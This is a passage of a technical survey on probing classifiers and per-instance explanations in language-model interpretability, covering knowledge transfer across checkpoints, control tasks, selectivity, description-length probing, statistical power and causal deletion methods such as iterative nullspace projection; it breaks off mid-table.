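# Probing classifiers and per-instance explanations: what they show about knowledge transfer in language-model training

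## What it means to track a model's knowledge during training

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses weights, the adjustable values set during training, to combine these numbers into new vectors, which it passes to the next layer. Each number in a layer's output vector is the activation of one neuron. A representation is the whole vector that the model computes for a word or a text at a given layer. The model converts the last layer's representation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

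Pretraining starts from random weights. The model computes probabilities for the next token at each position in a large body of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to lower the loss, −log p(next token | preceding tokens), which is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. Supervised fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and uses examples that people have labelled, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Continual training is a wider term for any further training of a trained model on new data, often in several stages.

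Developers can save a copy of a model's weights, called a checkpoint, at any point during training. By comparing a series of checkpoints, researchers can find out when a model acquired something, which they can't learn from the loss because it is a single average over all the text. For example, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) examined two models of the open Pythia family at 19 checkpoints between the first training step and step 143,000. They tracked twelve properties of words, from frequency to part of speech.

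### Transfer in one example

Knowledge transfer is the reuse, change or loss of what a model learned in one training stage when it meets new data or a new stage. In *TX-Ray*, Rethmeier, Kumar Saxena and Augenstein (2020) studied this in a network small enough to follow from start to finish. It was a single-layer LSTM with 1,500 neurons, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running state forward. They pretrained it to predict the next word in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, for 50 passes over the data, and saved checkpoints after passes 1, 48 and 49. They then ran the pretrained network on IMDB film reviews without changing its weights. Finally, they added a small classifier and fine-tuned the network on reviews labelled positive or negative until it reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of roughly 80%. During fine-tuning they dropped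 next-word prediction and froze the layer that turns words into vectors, so any change in the rest of the network had to come from the sentiment labels.

"Transfer" has several meanings here, each requiring a different comparison. To study zero-shot transfer, a researcher keeps the pretrained weights fixed, changes the text from encyclopedia articles to film reviews, and measures how well the patterns learned from the articles apply to the reviews. To see what fine-tuning changes, the researcher keeps the reviews fixed and compares the weights before and after. Rethmeier and colleagues call this "backward" transfer because knowledge in the labels moves into an already pretrained network. Studying forgetting also requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning, but the test must cover what pretraining taught, such as predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article. Severe loss of earlier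 abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

Change and forgetting are easy to confuse. Rethmeier and colleagues found a neuron that responded to quite different words once the network had learned to classify sentiment, and they left open whether this was catastrophic forgetting or reconfiguration by the labels. The older response may be gone, or other neurons may have taken it over. Even a network that no longer produces the right output may still hold the relevant information in its representations, so whether it has forgotten something depends on what counts as knowing it.

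### Three senses of "the model knows it"

Researchers say a model "knows" something in at least three senses. Information is decodable if a separate classifier can read it from the model's representations. It is used if the model's computation depends on it, so that removing or altering it changes the output. It is expressed if the model's output shows it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that neuroscientists had to learn to separate decodable from used information in the brain. The category of an object someone sees is decodable across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

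In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) found a large gap between the answers that could be decoded from models' representations and the answers the models gave. They asked eight models 80 yes/no questions about cause and effect in which the text contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear classifier reading the representation at the last token of the question recovered the answer supported by the text at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The models' own answers were correct between 35% and 52.5% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing.

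The evidence that the models use this information is mixed. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, Ding and Zhang looked for the direction along which the representation of a question differs from that of the same question with cause and effect swapped. Deleting this direction shrank the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two versions by 96%, while deleting a random direction did almost nothing. That is good evidence of use, though it comes from 30 pairs of questions that agree with common sense. Pushing the representation along the same direction did not reliably change the answers to questions that defy common sense.

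Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found less evidence that a model uses the information that can be decoded from it. They asked a small Gemma model to place bets after gains or losses that were either still on paper or already settled. One direction in the model's representations separated paper from settled outcomes, including on new prompts. Steering the model along that direction did not change the median bet at any of the five strengths they tried. A failed steering attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the model might use the information in a form that a single direction misses. Still, a reader who had seen only the decoding result would have wrongly expected steering to change the bets.

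"Expressed" also needs care, because a model's output is more than its top answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small counterexample, in which a question has two possible answers, A and B. The model always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. A always scores higher, so the model is wrong whenever B is correct, even though the right answer can always be determined from B's score, which is part of the output.

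For facts, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, allow for this by defining knowledge through ranking. For each question they form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score) / (all pairs).

They compute K once using the model's output probabilities and once using scores from a classifier trained on its representations. Over about 1,700 questions and three open models, K was on average 40% higher in relative terms with the classifier's scores, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

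The three kinds of knowledge need not grow together as a model trains. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights six pairings of a name with a task, then some distracting text, and then a question about which task belonged to one of the names. Early in training, at step 1,000, the model was wrong on 330 of 400 trials. A classifier trained on its representations picked the right task in 75 of those errors (23%), not far above the one in six expected from guessing. By step 143,000, the model still made 272 errors, but the classifier was right on 225 of them (83%). The model's answers had improved modestly, while the correct task had become much easier to decode from its representations when it answered wrongly. The two sets of errors differ, and the researchers chose which layer to read separately at each checkpoint, so the figures do not follow the same trials over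 time. Still, the gap is too wide to use either measure as a substitute for the other.

### Explaining a decision and explaining a model

Three families of method dominate the older literature on what language models learn. Probes, or probing classifiers, are separate classifiers that researchers train on a model's frozen representations to predict some property of the text. Per-instance attribution methods, of which layer-wise relevance propagation is a prominent example, score every token of one input by how much it contributed to one output. In analyses of linguistic properties, researchers study what a model has learned about grammar and meaning, such as parts of speech or subject-verb agreement, sometimes with probes and sometimes by testing whether the model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez,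 Wu and colleagues, 2026), work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and identified many kinds of information in activations, but left open what we can conclude from their presence.

*Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues, 2019) separates tools for understanding a model from tools for understanding its decisions, a distinction that helps to sort these methods. A decision tool explains individual outputs on specific inputs. For example, a heatmap over a review shows which words pushed a classifier towards "negative". A model tool shows what the network has learned in general, through its parameters and the patterns its parts respond to.

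Attribution is clearly a tool for understanding decisions, but it is less clear how to classify probes. Gehrmann and colleagues list a well-known probing study, on what translation models learn about word forms, among the tools for understanding models. Rethmeier and colleagues adopt the distinction but count probing tasks as tools for understanding decisions, because such studies score a classifier's performance on a labelled task and treat the network as a black box. Both classifications are defensible. A probe reads internal activations, which a black-box test does not, but its result is an accuracy on a set of labels, which does not by itself describe how the network arranges what it has learned.

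### The argument of 2020

Rethmeier and colleagues drew a strong conclusion from the state of these methods. Set out in steps, their argument runs as follows.

1. Knowledge transfer is a change between stages of training, and some of those stages involve no labels.
2. A probe finds only a property that somebody chose in advance and labelled, and the labels may fail in a new domain.
3. An attribution method explains the score behind one supervised prediction, for one input.
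4. Neither method therefore explains what a stage of training added, moved or removed.

The first step is close to a definition, and the running example supports it. Sentiment labels are used only in the final stage, after the network has learned from Wikipedia and been exposed to the reviews.

Rethmeier and colleagues make three criticisms of probes. Annotation is expensive, it is not guaranteed to stay reliable when the domain shifts, and probes can confirm only what a researcher already expected, which leaves unforeseen properties hidden that may be more important. They add that testing a hypothesis is a poor way to find out whether it was the interesting one to test. Their own experiment shows the problem with domain shift. They labelled words with an automatic part-of-speech tagger that was among the best available, and it gave sensible results on Wikipedia text but noticeably poor ones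 on noisier film reviews. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review by a leading practitioner of the method, concedes the third criticism. Researchers must choose the property beforehand, which limits them to existing annotated datasets, often in English, and to properties they already suspect are relevant. Belinkov knew of only one attempt to loosen this restriction, in which a probe grouped representations into clusters and found some categories that common datasets do not annotate.

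The complaint about attribution also has two parts, and the first is stronger. An explanation of one review concerns only that review, so an analyst who wanted a general picture would have to study a great many heatmaps, which Rethmeier and colleagues regard as a real burden. The second part, that attribution is restricted to supervised predictions, is easier to challenge. The network produces no sentiment score while it is learning from Wikipedia, but it does compute a score for every candidate next word, and an attribution method could in principle explain that score.

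The premises also don't fully support the conclusion, because they describe a single probe and a single explanation, while a researcher with checkpoints can repeat either one before and after each stage and compare the results. For probes, Rethmeier and colleagues can reply that even a long series follows only the properties on the list. Wang and colleagues have recently added that nobody has independently validated the assumption that a probe's rising accuracy mirrors the model's acquisition of a property. It is less obvious how to answer the objection for attribution.

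The conclusion is only that probing and per-instance explanations are insufficient. Rethmeier and colleagues propose describing each neuron by the words that activate it most across a whole corpus, and they present this as a complement to probing. A reader could accept that one heatmap explains only one review and still wonder whether ten thousand of them, computed before and after fine-tuning, would together show what the sentiment labels changed.

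## What a probing classifier measures

Probing a model before and after a training stage gives two accuracies to compare. Each is hard to interpret even on its own, because it depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model.

### A probing experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer's representations distinguish parts of speech. The word "run" is a verb in "they run every morning" and a noun in "a long run", so its part of speech depends on context. The researcher freezes a trained model's weights, feeds it sentences in which people have tagged every word with its part of speech, and stores the vector the model computes for each word at the chosen layer. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the researcher can average their vectors. The researcher then trains the probe to predict each tag from the stored vector alone, runs it on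 new sentences, and counts how often it picks the right tag.

Belinkov writes f for the original model, which maps an input x to an output ŷ after training on a dataset D_O. The model's representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g maps f_l(x) to a prediction ẑ of a property z, and the researcher trains and tests it on a second dataset, D_P, labeled for z. The probe's performance, usually its accuracy, is PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P). Only f and D_O concern the original model, so a researcher has to hold g and D_P fixed to attribute a difference between two checkpoints to training.

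The simplest probes are linear. They score each tag with a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and choose the tag with the highest score. One version, ridge regression, has an exact solution. Let H be a matrix whose rows are the training vectors, and let Z be a matrix with one column per tag, containing 1 where a word has that tag and 0 elsewhere. The weights W that minimise ‖HW − Z‖² + λ‖W‖² are

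W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀZ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ > 0 penalises large weights. A formula leaves nothing to chance in the fitting, which helps when the differences between checkpoints are small. Many studies instead use softmax regression, which also scores the tags linearly but needs step-by-step training, or a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network with one or more hidden layers between the vector and the tags.

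According to Belinkov, the method began with static word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. In 2015, Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from such vectors. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight probed a neural translation system because, unlike some earlier systems, it had no built-in syntax. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image models that year and compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues probed whole-sentence vectors. They took a classifier's success at predicting tense to mean that the encoder stores readable information about tense.

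### Untrained networks score well too

Zhang and Bowman (2018) give evidence in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* that a probe, unlike a thermometer, adds something of its own to the reading. They trained LSTMs on several tasks, including word prediction and translation, and probed them for parts of speech with a perceptron that had 1,000 hidden units. They also probed untrained LSTMs with random weights. Their baseline was a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, with the untrained network probed at its first layer and the best language model at its better layer.

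| Share of the labelled data used to train the probe | Lookup table | Untrained LSTM | Language model trained on 63 million sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the labelled data, the untrained network achieves more than half of the trained model's improvement over the lookup table. The pattern is similar for a much finer set of 1,327 grammatical categories, where the lookup table scores 71.6%, the untrained network 85.4% and the trained model 93.1%.

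A network with random weights has learned no grammar, but it still mixes the vectors of neighbouring words into each word's representation. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough examples learns to recover these neighbours and memorises which arrangements of words go with which tags. They tested this by training classifiers to name the word a fixed number of positions away, choosing from about 1,000 moderately frequent words. The classifiers did better with representations from untrained networks than with those from any trained network. Since training made neighbouring words harder to recover but still made tags easier to predict, memorised neighbours can't explain the trained networks' advantage in tagging.

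Random baselines are still needed for current architectures. In a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a simple probe on a randomly initialised BERT, a widely used language model, predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. The position paper, named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found "activity" in a dead fish, recommends repeating the whole analysis on networks with randomised weights. Twenty such networks are enough in principle for a test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value with B random networks is 1/(B + 1). The paper also recommends partially trained checkpoints as baselines. These are more useful for studying knowledge transfer because the checkpoint just before fine-tuning shows what was already readable when fine-tuning began, whereas a fully random network shows what is readable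 from the architecture without training.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the model and replaced the labels with random ones, whereas a random baseline keeps the labels and changes the model. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew a tag at random, in proportion to how common the tags are, and gave it to every occurrence of the word. "Run" might become an adjective everywhere and "the" a plural noun. These control labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn to predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

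Suppose two probes each tag 1,000 held-out words. A linear probe gets 950 of the real tags and 650 of the randomly assigned control tags right, for a selectivity of 30 percentage points. A larger probe gets 960 real tags and 920 control tags right, for a selectivity of 4 points. The larger probe gets 10 more real tags right, but also 270 more control tags, so its extra accuracy may reflect its capacity to memorise. If some test words never appeared in training, neither probe can get a perfect score on the control task except by luck.

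Hewitt and Liang ran this comparison on ELMo, a pretrained LSTM language model with two layers above its word vectors. They used hand-tagged newspaper text with 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences. The accuracies on ELMo's first layer, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
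| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

Accuracies on the real task are almost identical, while those on the control task range from 64% to 93%. Even the linear probe can memorise a great deal. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help here. At a typical setting, it lowered the two-layer probe's selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy.

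The choice is harder for syntax. In a second task, the probe had to find each word's grammatical parent, such as the verb a subject belongs to. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, reached 89.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6 points. A perceptron with two hidden layers reached 93.9%, but its selectivity was only 1.9 points. Always choosing the more selective probe would therefore lose nearly five points of accuracy, some of which probably reflect syntactic information that a bilinear probe can't extract. Hewitt and Liang accept that a perceptron may be the right choice here, provided the researcher tunes it for selectivity too.

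Hewitt and Liang also found an error that shows how a flexible probe can mislead. The perceptron often tagged "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, but the annotators had tagged it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suggest that the perceptron picked up separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" and combined them, in which case the combined category came from the probe rather than from ELMo.

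*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind selectivity, that the representation contributes nothing to success on the control task. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which made it the worst probe in the study by selectivity, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The model already encoded each word's identity, though not its random tag, and a representation that makes words easy to recognise makes their random tags easier to learn. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the representation and the probe's capacity.

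Belinkov also notes that random tags for words don't carry over easily to properties of whole sentences. Researchers can still apply the underlying idea by identifying a shortcut a probe might take and building a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when transplanted. Since earlier states succeed more often, a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. This difference, the selectivity, averaged 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, where a score of 0.5 is chance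 and 1 is perfect.

The choice of control determines which shortcut a study rules out. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) shuffles labels across the training sentences and counts a probe as successful only if it beats the shuffled version significantly and by at least 5%. This guards against lucky results. But shuffling leaves no consistent link between words and labels for the control probe to learn, so a probe that merely recognised particular words could still beat it. The study often addresses that risk by training a probe on one grammatical phenomenon and testing it on another.

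### How much information, and how easy to extract

Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a false dichotomy. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation h = f_l(x) reduces uncertainty about the property z:

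I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h).

H(z) is the entropy of the labels, the average number of bits needed to specify one, and H(z | h) is the entropy that remains once h is known. Nobody can compute H(z | h) directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy loss on new data is, in expectation, at least H(z | h). Subtracting that loss from H(z) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this definition a researcher should always use the best probe available, however complex.

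Pimentel and colleagues also object to how selectivity treats memorisation, since people who know a language have memorised a great many words. A control task gives each word one tag in all contexts, so the ideal solution is a lookup table, and choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly. They reply to the example of the company names that the perceptron was more accurate overall, so a researcher who relied on the linear probe would misread the representation more often.

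Their definition has an awkward consequence. By the data-processing inequality, a computation can lose information about z but never create it, so

I(z; f_l(x)) ≤ I(z; x).

If a network gives every word in every sentence a different vector, the sentence can in principle be recovered from the vector, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw text does. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this holds for BERT, apart from the limits of numerical precision, because two sentences are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same vector.

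The same argument applies to nearly any network with random weights. By this measure, neither pretraining nor any later stage adds information about grammar. A perfect probe would give the same result at every checkpoint, so it would be useless for studying what training changes. Pimentel and colleagues similarly conclude that, in general, we would learn about language from perfect probes but nothing about the representations. They suggest studying ease of extraction instead, though they do not define it.

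They proposed a more modest comparison. A control function c replaces the representation h with something simpler, such as a static vector for the word, and the information gain is I(z; h) − I(z; c(h)). For English parts of speech, the tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. With static vectors from fastText, a standard collection, 0.39 bits of uncertainty remained, and with multilingual BERT 0.23 bits. The gain from BERT was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the tags' entropy. Across eleven languages, the gain was positive in only five and never above 9%. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better than fastText in every language, but the largest gain was about 12%, in English.

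In Turkish, the estimated gain for parts of speech was −0.13 bits, although the true gain cannot be negative. Even the best of the 50 probes trained for each estimate had failed to extract all the relevant information from BERT, and the theory leaves out this difficulty of extraction. The two approaches may also differ less in practice than they seem to, since later work by Zhu and Rudzicz, cited by Belinkov, found control tasks and control functions almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

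### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, define ease of extraction by how few bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels when both already have the representations. Without a probe, sending one of 45 possible tags takes log₂45 ≈ 5.5 bits. With a shared probe, it takes −log₂p(z | h) bits, where p(z | h) is the probability the probe gives the correct tag. That is 1 bit if the probability is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits if it is 0.99. Bob doesn't have the probe at first, so the total must also include the bits needed to send it, which are many if the probe needs thousands of finely adjusted weights.

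Their variational code charges for the weights directly, adding a cost for each weight according to how precisely it must be set. Their online code avoids sending weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at full price, and both sides train the same probe on them. She uses it to send the next block more cheaply, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until the end. With K tags, t₁ labels in the first block and S blocks in all, the total is

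L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their representations),

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a few examples are enough to learn the rule, the later blocks are cheap and L is small. If the probe has to memorise the vocabulary, it keeps paying for words it has not yet seen.

On ELMo's first layer, with the same newspaper text and control task as Hewitt and Liang, a perceptron reached 97.5% accuracy on the real tags and 91.9% on the control tags. The online description length was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the control tags. The variational code showed a similar contrast. It also removed unneeded neurons during training, and of the 1,000 in each of two hidden layers, it kept 55 and 35 for the real tags but 272 and 260 for the control tags. With ELMo's static word vectors, accuracy was higher on the control task (96.3%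 against 93.7%) because a control tag depends only on the word, but the control tags still took 302 kilobits to send, against 173 for the real tags.

Voita and Titov then replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. On a larger collection of text, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% with the trained first layer and 95.7% with the random one, while the online code was 192 kilobits long with the trained layer and 294 with the random one. They present this as a large difference that accuracy conceals. Part of the contrast comes from how people read percentages near 100, because an accuracy of 95.7% means almost twice as many errors as 97.8%. Their evidence on stability is stronger. Across five random seeds, the ranking of ELMo's two layers by accuracy sometimes changed, but their description lengths stayed clearly apart. On the static word vectors, accuracy correctly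 separated real tags from control tags for only two of ten perceptrons of different sizes and depths, while description length did so for all ten.

The measures can lead to different answers to a simple question, such as which of ELMo's layers better represents parts of speech. The first two rows below come from Hewitt and Liang's linear probe and the third from Voita and Titov's perceptron.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
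|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity | 26.0 points | 31.4 points | 2 |
| Online description length | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | 1 |
| Mutual information with a perfect probe | equal | equal | neither |

Hewitt and Liang's explanation for their own two rows also fits the third. Individual words are probably easier to recognise at layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors, and knowing the word is a strong clue to its part of speech. This clue can improve a layer's score on description length, but selectivity discounts it. Description length is therefore the better measure of how easily a later component could obtain the tag. Selectivity comes closer to showing whether the layer represents parts of speech beyond the word's identity, although it penalises any layer from which words are easy to read.

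The distinction also matters when comparing checkpoints. If fine-tuning only made words easier to recognise, the probe's accuracy could rise and the code could shorten even if the model had learned no grammar. Reporting control results at both checkpoints would reveal this.

### When a failed probe is evidence of absence

A low score shows that a certain kind of probe, trained on a certain amount of data, failed to extract the information. Researchers have often taken it to mean that the model lacks the information, but by the data-processing argument, information about the text is almost never strictly absent. The property may be hard to extract, the probe may be too simple, or the experiment may be too small or too noisy to detect a signal that is there. Hewitt and Liang's results on grammatical parents illustrate the problem of a probe that is too simple, since the bilinear probe missed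 something that the perceptron found.

The size a probing experiment needs to be depends on statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a way to plan comparisons between two probes or two models. The researcher runs a small pilot study, measures the difference in accuracy, and calculates how much training data would keep each accuracy within half that difference of its best possible value. In their case studies, the recommended datasets always gave a power above 0.8, the usual target. However, the formula behind the recommendations miscounts the possible linear probes. It multiplies the number of weights by the 2³² values each can take, but the correct count is 2³² raised to the power of the number of weights. With that count, the formula would require far more data than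 any probing study has, so the support for the recommendations comes from the case studies.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, analyse cases where a single probe finds nothing. They trained linear probes on six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, to detect, for instance, whether a sentence mentioned a man or a woman. They measured success with AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is chance. When every sentence contained a demographic marker, AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When they mixed in neutral sentences with random labels, so that only 30% of 300 sentences contained markers, AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, although the models had not changed.

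When the two classes are far apart, the best possible AUC depends only on α, the share of sentences with a marker. Draw one sentence from each class. If at least one has a marker, which happens with probability α(2 − α), the probe orders them correctly, and otherwise it has to guess. This gives

AUC = ½ + α(2 − α)/2,

or 0.755 when α is 0.3. Under Hai and Li's assumptions no classifier can do better, so a more powerful probe is no remedy for dilution.

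Chance makes AUC vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√(3n), where n is the number of test sentences, split equally between the classes. With 300 sentences, a result must reach about 0.555 to be significant at the 5% level. Even an ideal probe reaches that on average only if 5% to 6% of the sentences carry the marker. If fewer do, the probe will probably fail, whatever the model represents. By the same formulas, a power of 0.8 at α = 0.05 requires about 870 test sentences. Real probes need more, because they must also learn the right direction from limited data. In simulations, they succeeded half the time when the share of marked sentences was 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum. Hai and Li recommend reporting a null result below the threshold as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

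It is also easy to find an effect where none exists. Hai and Li ran their full procedure on pure noise, splitting each dataset into training and test parts in five ways. When they treated the five splits as independent experiments, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gave them 22% to 37% of the time. Widening the assumed spread by a factor of 1.4 brought the rate below 5%, except in a deliberately faulty setup that reused sentences.

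The thresholds may not carry over to grammar, since Hai and Li studied demographic words, which produce unusually well-separated representations. The classes overlap more for a subtler property, and the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between them. A failed probe is still good evidence of absence if the experiment had enough power to detect an effect large enough to matter, and if the same probe, with the same number of examples, succeeds where the property is known to be readable, such as at another layer or an earlier checkpoint. If more flexible probes also fail, the conclusion extends to them.

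Inaccurate labels can weaken a probe too. Rethmeier and colleagues, for instance, used a tagger that struggles with film reviews. A probe trained and tested on its tags might do worse on the reviews than on Wikipedia even if the network represented parts of speech equally well in both, because wrong tags add noise, much as neutral sentences do. To check whether the tags or the network caused the drop, a researcher could have people correct a sample of the review tags and score the probe on that sample, though a probe trained on bad tags may still do poorly. Comparing two checkpoints on the same reviews removes most of the problem, because both probes face the same wrong tags, but the noise still makes a small change harder to detect.

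## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

If a probe reads tense from a model's representations with high accuracy and high selectivity, this shows that the representations carry information about tense, but not that the model uses it. Concluding that the model uses it requires another premise, that representations carry only what later layers use. There is some reason to expect this, since training adjusts the weights to lower the loss and might keep only what helps. But the usual loss doesn't penalise a model for carrying information that makes no difference to its output.

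*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tests whether a model uses what probes find, on a task with a known solution. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, pass information between positions through a mechanism called attention. In this study they processed nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could read nesting depth, a distance, and the most recent open bracket from the representations. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the most recent open bracket ruined it.

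### Properties that could not help with the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the premise on language. Their models read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From MultiNLI, a large collection of such pairs, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. In this control dataset, tense is always the same, so it can't help to tell one answer from another. They trained one model on these 69,652 pairs and another on an equally large sample of the full collection, then froze both and trained probes to distinguish past from present tense in new sentences. They repeated the procedure for the number of the subject and of the object, keeping only singular ones. For an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its states, the probes' accuracies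 in per cent were as follows, where guessing gives 50:

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on pairs where the property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The words that signalled each property did not overlap between the probe's training and test data, so memorised words can't explain the result. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained models on the full collection from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, the control dataset made little difference (63.1%, against 63.8% with ordinary pairs).

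Automatic rules selected the past-tense pairs and agreed with existing tense labels only 89% of the time, so the pairs probably included some present-tense sentences. A second experiment avoids this problem. The task was to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into a random half of the strings. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance. They did worse on smaller networks, even though those networks performed the main task equally well. This suggests that spare capacity is one reason models keep irrelevant information.

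These experiments show that a property can be decodable without being useful in training, but not whether the model trained on ordinary pairs uses tense. To find out, a researcher has to change the representation and see what happens to the output.

### Deleting a property and measuring the damage

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, a way to delete a property. For a property with two values, it works as follows.

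1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. It scores a representation x by w·x, where w is a direction scaled to length 1.
2. Subtract from every representation its component along w, which gives x′ = x − (w·x)w. The score of x′ is always 0, so this classifier can no longer tell the two values apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered representations, since another direction may also carry the property, and delete its direction too.
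4. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the score is 2 and x′ = (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. The vectors that score 0 form the classifier's nullspace, which gives the method its name. For a property with more than two values, each round removes several directions.

The method removes only information that a linear classifier can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to word vectors in which a linear classifier could perfectly separate words with male associations from words with female associations. After 35 rounds of removal, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

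In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this procedure to test what BERT relies on. They deleted a property from BERT's last layer, passed the altered representations to the component that predicts words, and measured the change in accuracy. Since any deletion might lower accuracy, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they supplied the labels for the deleted property and retrained the word-prediction component. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop.

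The table gives their results as percentages. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction after deleting the property | Word prediction after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
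| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

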